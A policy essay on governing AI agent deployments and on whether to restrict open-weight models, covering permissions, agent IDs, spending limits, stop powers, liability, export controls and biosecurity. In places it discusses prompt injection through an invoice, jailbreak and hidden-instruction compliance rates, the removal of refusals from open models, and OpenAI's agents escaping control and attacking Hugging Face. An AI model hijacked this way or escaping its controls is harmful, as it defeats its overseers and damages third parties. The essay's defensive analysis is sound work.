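The deployer controls what the agent is allowed to do. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting agents. One of the new risks listed in the American agency's announcement (CISA, 2026) is privilege escalation, in which a system gains permissions that nobody meant to give it.

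Many agents get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth suits agents poorly because the list of permissions in a token stays the same after the token is issued, even if circumstances change, and because OAuth's designers didn't plan for agents that pass parts of a job to other agents.

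Ibrahim and Li of Huawei propose treating each grant of permission as a contract, with software checking its terms at every action. A grant might expire after ten seconds, apply only on secure hardware, or let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Each agent has its own identity instead of using an employee's. When an agent delegates a task, it can pass on only part of the permissions it received, and a record traces the delegations back to the person who started them.

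For example, a manager could allow agent C to spend $20,000 on office supplies this week. C could then allow a second agent to spend up to $500 on paper before five o'clock. Anyone who took over the second agent could steal at most $500, and only until five.

In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, many sandboxes shared one credential, so the company could not withdraw it from one agent without affecting the rest. At Binance the same year, attackers used stolen credentials to install their own program nine days after taking over the engineers' computers. If those credentials had expired every day, the attackers might have had to break in again, giving Binance another chance to detect them.

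Narrow permissions do not stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. A fraudster can hide instructions in an invoice, and the agent may then pay the fraudster an amount well within its limit. Irreversible actions therefore also need a person's approval. If only 100 of C's 2,000 steps move money or commit the company to something, reviewing those would cost about $130 in wages, compared with $2,700 for all of them. The reviewer would also be more likely to read each request than someone who has to approve thousands.

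There is some dispute about who should have the last word on such actions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that it should be the deployer, because a model's developer does not know the contract, the supplier or the company's approval rules, and does not answer for the result. Wang compared official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and found more support for shared responsibility than for developer control, though the EU leans furthest towards developer control. Wang accepts that developers should still hold back models with the most dangerous capabilities. The paper also promotes a product-like system for recording deployers' decisions.

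The argument is more convincing about knowledge than about consequences. When C's mistakes spread, other firms bear most of the loss, so a deployer with the final say over payments may be too lax about checking them unless those firms run their own checks or can recover their losses.

### Counterparties that ask who is responsible

Other firms can refuse to deal with an agent until they know who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that would be needed for this and compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer regardless of how well each driver was trained.

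A bank, a cloud service or a registry of web addresses could ask an agent for an agent ID and a link to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. The ID identifies a particular running agent rather than the model behind it. Number plates similarly let the authorities find a car's owner without displaying the owner's name.

If each agent has an ID, a bank can block one faulty agent and leave the owner's other agents running. Several firms can discover that their complaints concern the same agent. If an agent divides a harmful job among sub-agents, the sub-agents' IDs can link them to the original agent. Existing tools do this badly because a login token works with only one service, and internet addresses change and are often shared.

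An ID could also carry certificates that state which tools the agent has or how often a person reviews its work, but similar certificates have a discouraging history. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. A 2009 analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the sites that most needed to reassure visitors were the most likely to seek it. Someone would need to inspect the issuer of a certificate for agents, and the certificate should cover only things that an outsider can verify, such as a list of tools, rather than a promise that the agent will never break a rule.

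Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents. If agents used their own interface to a bank, the bank could close it during an emergency, such as a self-spreading message that hijacks agents, while people kept using the website. But agents can already shop through websites built for humans, so the separate channel would have to attract them by being better, for example by being faster or allowing more requests. Attracting them gets harder as they become more skilled at using ordinary sites.

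The most serious objection to agent identity is privacy. A database linking agents to their owners could leak, expose whistleblowers, or discourage people from saying unpopular things. Criminals could also use IDs to pick out valuable targets. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and do not want identity checks for every use. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only for a purpose such as legal action, or the agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who.

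The objection is weak against C because banks have to know their customers anyway. It is stronger where anonymity is valuable and agents can still do damage, such as on social media. For those services, proof that the agent acts for a real person seems a better compromise than a name, though neither should be required to read a public web page.

An agent's ID is useless until other parties recognise it and ask for it, whereas a deployer that limits its agent's permissions benefits at once. A bank that insists on IDs may lose business to one that does not. Regulators could solve this problem most easily in banking, where they already require every bank to check identities.

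### Cloud hosts and local hardware

A deployer without its own hardware must rent some or use a service that runs the model. The host can check who the customer is, how much computing it uses and from which region. Ansari compares this to the rules against money laundering, under which banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify customers and report suspicious transactions. A host's task is harder than a bank's because customers' programs send it vast numbers of small requests, and each request may look ordinary.

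The large services already identify their account holders, though not always as thoroughly as banks do, and keep some records. In May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept most of its logs for 90 days. Some OpenAI customers could arrange for the company to keep no logs. An investigator who learned of a harmful deployment four months later might therefore find none. Keeping logs longer would help, but it would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. Logs of accounts, times and amounts of computing reveal much less about customers than logs of everything they typed.

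A host can also add its own safeguards. Google, for example, scans pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models through its platform for child abuse images. This matters for open weights because training the refusals out of a model does not change the host's filter. Ansari notes that such outside controls can survive changes to the model that defeat its internal safeguards.

None of this works if the customer moves to a careless host abroad, joins a network that splits each request among many people's computers, or runs the model at home. The model in deployments A, B and C fits on a laptop, so none of them needs a host.

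How much that matters depends on what else the deployment needs. If C runs on a computer in the company's office, its payments still go through a bank and its orders still go to suppliers. B still needs the code repository. But an AI can advise someone on committing a crime without dealing with any counterparty, and an agent that breaks into computers doesn't need their owners to grant it access. Deployment rules do little against either, so limiting misuse requires other tools, such as screening orders for dangerous materials.

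### Spending limits and the power to stop

A spending limit is more reliable when the bank enforces it, because a payment above the limit then fails whatever the agent does. An agent may misread or ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions. The market-access rule similarly requires brokers to keep direct control of their risk checks instead of leaving them to customers.

Limits on speed are also useful because they give people time to react. With a limit of ten payments an hour, a faulty agent that makes payments of $5,000 can lose at most $50,000 before an hourly check.

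The obvious way around such limits is to split one deployment into many. A hundred agents that may each spend $5,000 can together spend $500,000, even if each is too small for the rules to cover. Rule 15c3-5 deals with this by setting limits for each customer "in the aggregate". A bank could likewise add up the payments of all of a company's agents, if it knows who owns them.

Spreading the agents across ten banks makes this harder, because each bank would see only $50,000. A regulator could require companies to declare their total, and most companies with accounts to audit and a reputation to protect would probably comply, but a fraudster would use false names. Chan and colleagues describe a person who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. Splitting is therefore mainly a bookkeeping problem when firms are identifiable, but it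 remains a serious weakness when criminals are involved.

Somebody also needs the power to switch the system off. At Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Once the losses began, the technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

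In June 2026, OpenAI's staff also let a run continue after an alert. A named person with the formal power to stop a system will probably hesitate too, unless the deployer has written down in advance what should trigger a stop and made clear that a false alarm will not harm that person's career. In the clearest cases, such as spending above a fixed total, the system should stop automatically.

Stopping an agent can cause problems too, because it may have half-finished orders or other systems may rely on it. A stop plan therefore has to cover who will contact the suppliers, which actions the company can reverse and how people will do the work in the meantime.

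### How much of this exists already?

Ansari used documents from Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to survey 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. The survey divides them into monitoring, verification (evidence that the monitoring records are true) and enforcement. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. These include usage meters, account identification, rate limits, permissions for agents' tools, sandboxes and procedures for suspending customers. Regulators would not have to wait for these tools to be invented, because companies have already built them for their own purposes, such as billing and preventing abuse.

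Of the other five, two need integration work, two need research and one is speculative. Most of the gaps are in verification. For example, the commercial services do not yet give customers cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three resource levels and four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model). These ratings are much less encouraging than the count of 15.

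| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| Deployer with the resources of a state | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and three partly effective: proof from secure hardware, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. A state can run models on its own machines, where no company meters, filters or suspends its use of them. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous, since it depends on the state still needing a commercial platform to operate at scale.

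The zero matters for espionage and war, but it is weak evidence about ordinary companies. The firm that runs C needs its bank account and can't simply leave the jurisdiction. A government that ignored rules on deployments would presumably also ignore rules on training.

The survey covers commercial services, so it has no ratings for open-weight models on people's own machines, where most of these mechanisms would not apply. A mechanism with a technical basis may also need changes before it works as a safeguard. For example, a rate limit designed for billing may be far too high to prevent harm. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but nobody rechecked the ratings of how well the mechanisms resist adversaries. Ansari also searched the companies' documents, including an Amazon manual of about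 4,800 pages, by keyword instead of reading them in full.

Goemans and colleagues concede that some of the practical, legal and technical barriers to governing agents, systems and cloud services may be impossible to overcome. The survey suggests that technical barriers are the smaller part of the problem for cooperative companies.

### Reports, liability and insurance

The remaining tools apply after something has gone wrong, though they can also change what deployers do beforehand.

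Incident reports let other firms learn from a failure. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, a question an outside investigator might have raised.

Ansari takes two lessons from aviation. Reporting works better when it is separate from blame, and investigators should be independent of both the airlines and the regulator. A third lesson comes from medicine, where regulators themselves collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. If people harmed by an agent could report to a public body, its deployer could not hide the incident by staying silent. The main danger is that the body would receive too many trivial reports. Reporting thresholds can reduce the number,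 but the regulator would have to adjust them as it learned which small failures came before large ones.

Deployers should still sometimes pay for harm, even if reports are separated from blame. A law could stop courts from using a firm's own report against it while letting victims sue on other evidence. Liability is needed because of the gap in Wang's argument: a deployer may bear only part of the losses its mistakes cause. C's two expected mistakes cost $100,000 directly and $1 million once they have spread. Suppose the deployer bears the first $100,000 and other firms bear the remaining $900,000. A control that costs $200,000 and prevents half the mistakes would save $500,000 in total, but only $50,000 for the deployer. A deployer that counts only its own losses will therefore not buy the control unless it has to compensate the other firms.

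The deployer need not be the only party liable. Buytaert points out that in many US states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer later causes. By analogy, a vendor that sold an agent with unlimited spending switched on by default might share the liability. The developer of the underlying weights would usually be less connected to a spending limit that someone else set.

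A company that is held liable cannot pay more than it has. If C's owner has assets of $300,000, the victims bear most of a $1 million loss, and the owner has less reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance addresses both problems, because the insurer can compensate victims and charge more to firms with poor controls. Saparning designed the deployment certificate partly so that insurers could read it automatically.

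Insurers need data to set premiums, though, and there is no public count of deployments or their failures. They also rely on claims arriving at different times. If hundreds of clients use the same model, a single fault in it could make them all claim at once. Early policies will therefore probably have low limits and many exclusions, and some of the largest risks may remain uninsured.

### Grading the three deployments

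The table applies all of this to the three deployments and grades each by its adjusted exposure. Light controls apply below $1,000, standard controls from $1,000 to $1 million, and strict controls above $1 million. These thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any law.

| | A: chatbot on a laptop | B: coding agent | C: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted exposure before review | $0 | $10,000 | $1 billion |
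| Grade | Light | Standard | Strict |
| Permissions | None | Access to one repository, expiring after each task; an engineer approves changes before live use | Approved suppliers only, renewed weekly; a manager approves payments and contracts |
| Identity | None | The agent's own name in the company's logs | Agent ID and responsible company, shown to the bank and suppliers |
| Cloud host, if there is one | Ordinary account | Ordinary account | Verified business customer, with longer retention of logs |
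| Limits | None | Cap on changes per hour | Cap on total spending by all the company's agents, enforced by the bank |
| Power to stop | The user | The engineering team's leader | A named manager on call, plus an automatic stop |
| After a failure | No special duty | Internal record; ordinary liability | Report to a regulator; liability for other firms' losses; insurance |

Small firms could reasonably worry about the last column. A $20,000 audit is trivial for a company with $1 billion in revenue but costs a company with $1 million 2% of its revenue. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest AI laboratories can satisfy might protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. Rules for deployers could have the same effect if they required the same paperwork from every company.

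Grading by exposure avoids much of this. A small firm rarely needs an agent that can spend $100 million. If it caps C at $20,000 a week and reviews purchases weekly, its adjusted exposure is $200,000, so the standard controls apply and it does not have to report to a regulator or buy special insurance. The firm would still need a spending cap at its bank, but the bank could offer that as a setting, and software vendors could supply expiring permissions by default. The remaining burden is mostly staff time, and a company without the staff to review its agent's purchases each week should probably not let the agent make them.

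The scheme is weakest at the boundary between standard and strict, where a company can save money by declaring an exposure of $990,000. Spot checks of actual permissions and bank limits would catch some understated declarations. An insurer or court would also catch some by refusing to accept a declared limit that nothing enforced, like the $2 million limit at Knight.

None of the controls in the table would stop a person from using deployment A to plan a crime.

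## Can misuse be limited without restricting who holds the weights?

Someone who plans a crime with a chatbot still needs things that other people control. A bioterrorist needs materials, a fraudster needs a bank to move the money, and a hacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed. Suppliers and banks can refuse to help, and potential victims can fix their flaws, without knowing which model the criminal used. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay against holding open models back, points to banks, social media platforms, security companies, and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA as places where misuse can be limited.

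### Defences outside the model

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The main weakness of this screening is that some companies don't do it. If companies with 80% of the market screened their orders and caught 95% of the dangerous ones, they would stop 76% of attackers who picked a company at random, but none of those who looked for a company that doesn't screen. Getting the last few companies to screen would therefore help more than perfecting the check at the others. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the spot, so the makers of those machines would have to build in a similar check.

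Screening is one of several safeguards in Anthropic's policy proposals. According to The Decoder, the proposals also include early-warning systems, forensic methods for tracing an attack, protective equipment, hardened building systems and using AI to develop countermeasures faster. These would still help if somebody got past the screening, and most would also help in a natural epidemic.

Fraud controls deal with larger numbers of cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 fraudsters with agents took $5 million a week. If platforms removed half of the fraudsters' accounts before they reached anybody, and banks then stopped half of the remaining payments, losses would fall to $1.25 million a week. Losses would return to $5 million if the number of fraudsters doubled and each agent also worked for twice as long. The controls also delay honest payments. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and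 a bank's check stops half the frauds but wrongly holds 1% of honest payments, the bank delays about 200 honest payments for each fraud it stops.

In computer security, defenders can repair a flaw before most attackers are able to use it, so much depends on how long they have.

### The adaptation buffer

New abilities usually appear first in a few expensive closed models and reach everyone else later, as costs fall and other developers catch up. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using that time to strengthen society's defences, instead of trying to keep the ability rare permanently.

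How much a buffer achieves depends on how fast defenders work. If the owners of vulnerable systems repair half of the remaining ones every h months, the share still exposed after a buffer of B months is

0.5^(B ÷ h)

AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability implies a buffer, B, of four to seven months before everyone has the ability. After four months, 6% of systems are still exposed if h, the time needed to repair half of the exposed systems, is one month, but 79% are if h is twelve months. Extending the buffer to seven months would lower the 79% to 67%, and halving h would lower it to 63%. The share still exposed depends only on the ratio of B to h, so doubling the speed of repair reduces it as much as doubling the buffer.

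In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web, vetted organisations in the company's Project Glasswing get early use of its models to find and fix security flaws, but don't receive the weights.

The models found flaws much faster than people repaired them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% after seven months. Much of the buffer was gone by then, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 had caught up with GPT-5.5 at writing exploits in August. GPT-5.5 had scored about three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview in the spring.

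The 4% figure probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. Maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and the organisations in the project may have repaired private software that never appears there. Some reports must also have been too recent for a fix. But a fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. Glasswing is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but it also suggests that there are now too few people to check reports, write fixes and get them installed. Anthropic's proposals include money and effort for securing open-source and older software, which would address this shortage more directly than finding more flaws.

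### Defenders who needed open weights

Early access helps only the defenders whom a company has chosen in advance. When Hugging Face began to investigate the break-in of July 2026, it tried leading closed models first. According to its account, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), its staff had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI's attacking agents were running without such filters. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, and completed the analysis.

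The case shows a drawback of relying on closed models, since a defender in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a provider to review its account. Providers could reduce this problem by vetting security teams beforehand and relaxing the filters for them, but a small organisation that had never expected an attack would probably not have been vetted in time.

Defenders may not need every model to be open. GLM-5.2 was far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, but it was good enough to reconstruct the attack because reading logs is easier than inventing attacks. A rule that restricted only models far better at attacking than GLM-5.2 would still have let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2.

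### Why some people would restrict release or training

The defences described so far work best when victims can recover and learn. A bank can tighten its checks after suffering losses, but nobody can take back a contagious pathogen or published weights. *Beyond the Binary* warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because testers may discover a dangerous ability only after people have used it.

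Biology is the usual example of a harm that could arrive before defences are ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme. If a defence takes three years and the buffer lasts six months, the world is exposed for two and a half years.

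This argument depends on the phrase "widely available materials". If an attacker still needs to order from a DNA company, screening can stop the attack whatever information the model provides. If not, there are few other points where anyone could intervene. The 2025 laboratory trial is too old to show how much current models would help. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that, within a few months in 2025, four leading developers disclosed that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts.

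A restriction could be narrow. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, considered restricting the weights of particular models trained on biological data and requiring government approval before release. Few office workers or programmers would need such a model, so withholding it would mostly burden biologists, who could apply for access.

Restricting training goes further than restricting release. The reason to do it is that a trained model can do harm before anyone publishes it. A rule about release doesn't stop thieves from stealing the weights, or the developer's own agents from getting out of control, as OpenAI's did.

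### What Amodei proposed

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. American officials began to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open weights. Two days later an industry letter defended open weights, and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

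In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The second is misuse and badly aligned models, where open weights may be more dangerous than closed ones.

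Amodei asked for three measures instead. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to undergo safety tests before release. He accepts that the tests would need to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

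The statement rejects a ban on open weights as a category but leaves room for bans on particular models. Testers would have to assume that holders will remove an open model's refusals, while a closed model keeps its filters. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite results. If developers may not release a model that fails, a test that applies the same standard to open and closed models will still restrict open releases more.

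The legislative plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) makes that consequence more likely. It would require companies to assess risks when they train or use models internally as well as when they release them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests, and that outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety and security.

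Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan. It delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

The internal rules would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a clear advantage over rules that begin at release. Whether they would have prevented the break-in depends on who reads the assessments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's direction but doubts that its reports and tests would constrain companies much, since a company could write a report that satisfied only the letter of the law. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers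 Warn*, wants to go much further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

Slowing the leading American developers could also shorten the adaptation buffer. If they lost three months and Chinese developers lost none, a lead of four to seven months would shrink to one to four months. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes Amodei's plan to slow the followers too, by combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, better protection of weights and action against distillation. The lead would still shrink if Chinese developers depend on their own research, but if they depend heavily on distilling American models, they would also slow down because there would be less to copy.

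### Opening a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes levels of access between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Testers would first examine what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping a person with some training make a pathogen. Developers could publish models that pose little risk, which may be most of them. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, developers would let only verified researchers download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank give data to approved scientists. Others could use the model in a sandbox without downloading it. Some models might never be safe enough to share in any of these ways.

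Verified downloads reduce the number of holders, but a leak from one researcher undoes the restriction for everybody. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the file each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63%. Sandboxes avoid this problem and are the safer choice for the most dangerous models, though they give researchers somewhat less freedom to alter the model.

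Legal conditions on a download are no substitute for restricting who holds the weights. The paper reports that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence forbade military use. It describes technical protections as more promising, such as training that makes safeguards hard to remove, encrypted weights and "unlearning", which deletes dangerous knowledge from a model, but all of these are at an early stage. If one of them worked reliably, much of the dispute would disappear, because a developer could publish a model without its most dangerous abilities.

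Any staged system also needs developers to agree on the stages. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model with better overall benchmark scores. The comparison is loose because benchmark scores do not measure danger, but if the two models were similarly dangerous, Anthropic's precautions restricted only its own customers.

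### The case for leaving weights open

The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Its economic argument is that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, choose cheaper models for simple tasks, and avoid depending on one supplier. Its security argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company's staff would. The signatories also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

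The letter admits that open weights carry distinct risks, but recommends protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for fraud, but for engineered pandemics it would mean waiting until one had happened before acting.

Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. The evidence for each side comes from a different field. Hugging Face benefited from an open model, but a better model doesn't give a hospital a quick way to protect people from a new virus.

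Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia profits from any model that needs chips. OpenAI's signature shows that business interests do not predict every position, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who sell neither model access nor chips.

The AI Frontiers essay argues more generally against precaution. It says governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise workers, small firms and public agencies would have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies, which the essay compares to feudalism. Users of a closed model cannot inspect it properly, adapt it fully or be sure what happens to their data. The essay adds that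 under laws with a size threshold, an open developer that crosses the threshold abruptly faces uncertain liability for whatever strangers do with its model.

In August 2025 the essay could claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is no longer true for hacking. Its principle still holds because it concerns the standard of proof, not what models could do at the time. The essay also accepts that frontier developers could, if necessary, be required to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision to publish. Amodei wants much the same tests, though he disagrees with the essay about who should decide when the results are alarming but uncertain.

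Restrictions may also shift risk instead of reducing it. Countries with little computing power rely on open weights to run AI services that they control. If they lost legal access, some users would turn to leaked copies or untested models. Some might choose DeepSeek's models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

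The first figure matters little for a determined criminal, who can remove the refusals from any open model. The second figure is very important for ordinary deployments, because a rule meant to limit misuse could make a company's purchasing agent more dangerous if the company moved it to a model that attackers could hijack more easily. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same test, so both the number and the quality of available open models matter.

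### Between a ban and no rule

Several proposals keep open weights legal but attach conditions to them. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but says this is no reason to exempt open models from the duty to reduce risks. Buytaert would block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Like the adaptation buffer, it depends on how quickly protections can be put in place compared with how quickly the danger arrives.

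The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade. The leading American developers would get the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk tests. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the developers' secrets. The institute acknowledges that few models may meet all these conditions.

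With a schedule, defenders would know roughly when an ability was going to spread and could plan repairs around the date. Its supporters could make more of this advantage. But the developers would be publishing reluctantly. A company that preferred to keep its model closed would have little reason to make it pass the tests, unless it would lose the legal protection after repeated failures.

Export controls are another way to limit misuse. A June 2026 order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, even inside the United States. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the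 models off for everyone.

Even this control over a closed model had an uncertain legal basis. Lawfare notes that export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Published weights are even harder to control. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. One candidate is chips, which developers need in large numbers to train a leading model. Another is the cloud hosts that run open models for customers.

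Controls on hosts miss the most capable attackers. War on the Rocks argues that those who host or publish open-weight models should bear some responsibility for harm, but predicts that sophisticated attackers will move to platforms that American law cannot reach. Just Security argues that requiring everyone who downloads a model to prove their identity would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the country. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that existing export rules meant to stop biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

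### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a licensing scheme would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts sometimes treat code as speech when people write it to express ideas, but lawyers disagree about whether weights qualify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to communicate with each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

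An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to count as pure speech. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason and choose the least restrictive means. Preventing a pandemic is certainly a compelling reason, but the government would find it harder to show that DNA screening and other measures outside the model were not enough. A court might therefore end up examining the same evidence used in the policy debate. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that weights and outputs have some connection with free speech but that this does not make every safety law suspect.

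Nobody knows whether the courts will treat model weights as speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. For weights, this would mean published criteria, a deadline for the tests and a right of appeal. The unpublished letter to Anthropic had none of the openness such a scheme would need. The protections would be worth having even if weights are not speech, because they would limit a government's power to favour friendly companies.

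### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about how fast abilities spread. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. The US government's testers put the best Chinese open models six to eight months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. If that gap persists, an American rule on release would delay the spread of an ability by months at most, and a rule that covers only American models may not delay it at all.

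Governments could still change the pace. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled limits. In the autumn, China proposed export controls on its own AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the flow of models, not that it has decided to. If Beijing did stop it, the buffer would lengthen for everyone even without American restrictions, though copies of existing models would remain.

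People also disagree about the strength of defences. The signatories of the industry letter expect wide access to improve them, but Amodei expects attackers to gain more than defenders in biology. Repair times, the share of DNA orders that companies screen, and the results of new laboratory trials would help settle this, even if the wider argument about openness remains unresolved.

People who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether to withhold a model if they differ on how severe the worst case would be. Suppose withholding it would cost society $5 billion a year in lost benefits and remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of one disaster.

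| Disaster | Loss if it happens | Expected loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Pandemic | $20 trillion | $20 billion |
| Pandemic, with defences that stop 90% of attempts | $20 trillion | $2 billion |

With these invented figures, withholding the model is worthwhile only in the second row. In the third, defences outside the model mean that withholding it is no longer worthwhile, which is why someone can fear pandemics and still prefer DNA screening to limits on weights. The calculation treats a pandemic like any other loss. Someone who thinks that some disasters could permanently end or cripple civilisation would put a far larger number in the second column, and even very good defences might then not be enough.

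If a rival publishes an equally capable model six months later, withholding this one gives up six months of benefits and avoids six months of risk. If the rival publishes sooner, both amounts shrink together, so the comparison between them stays the same. The work defenders do during the delay can outlast it, but at the rate in Anthropic's ledger, they would have repaired only a small part of the flaws they already knew about.
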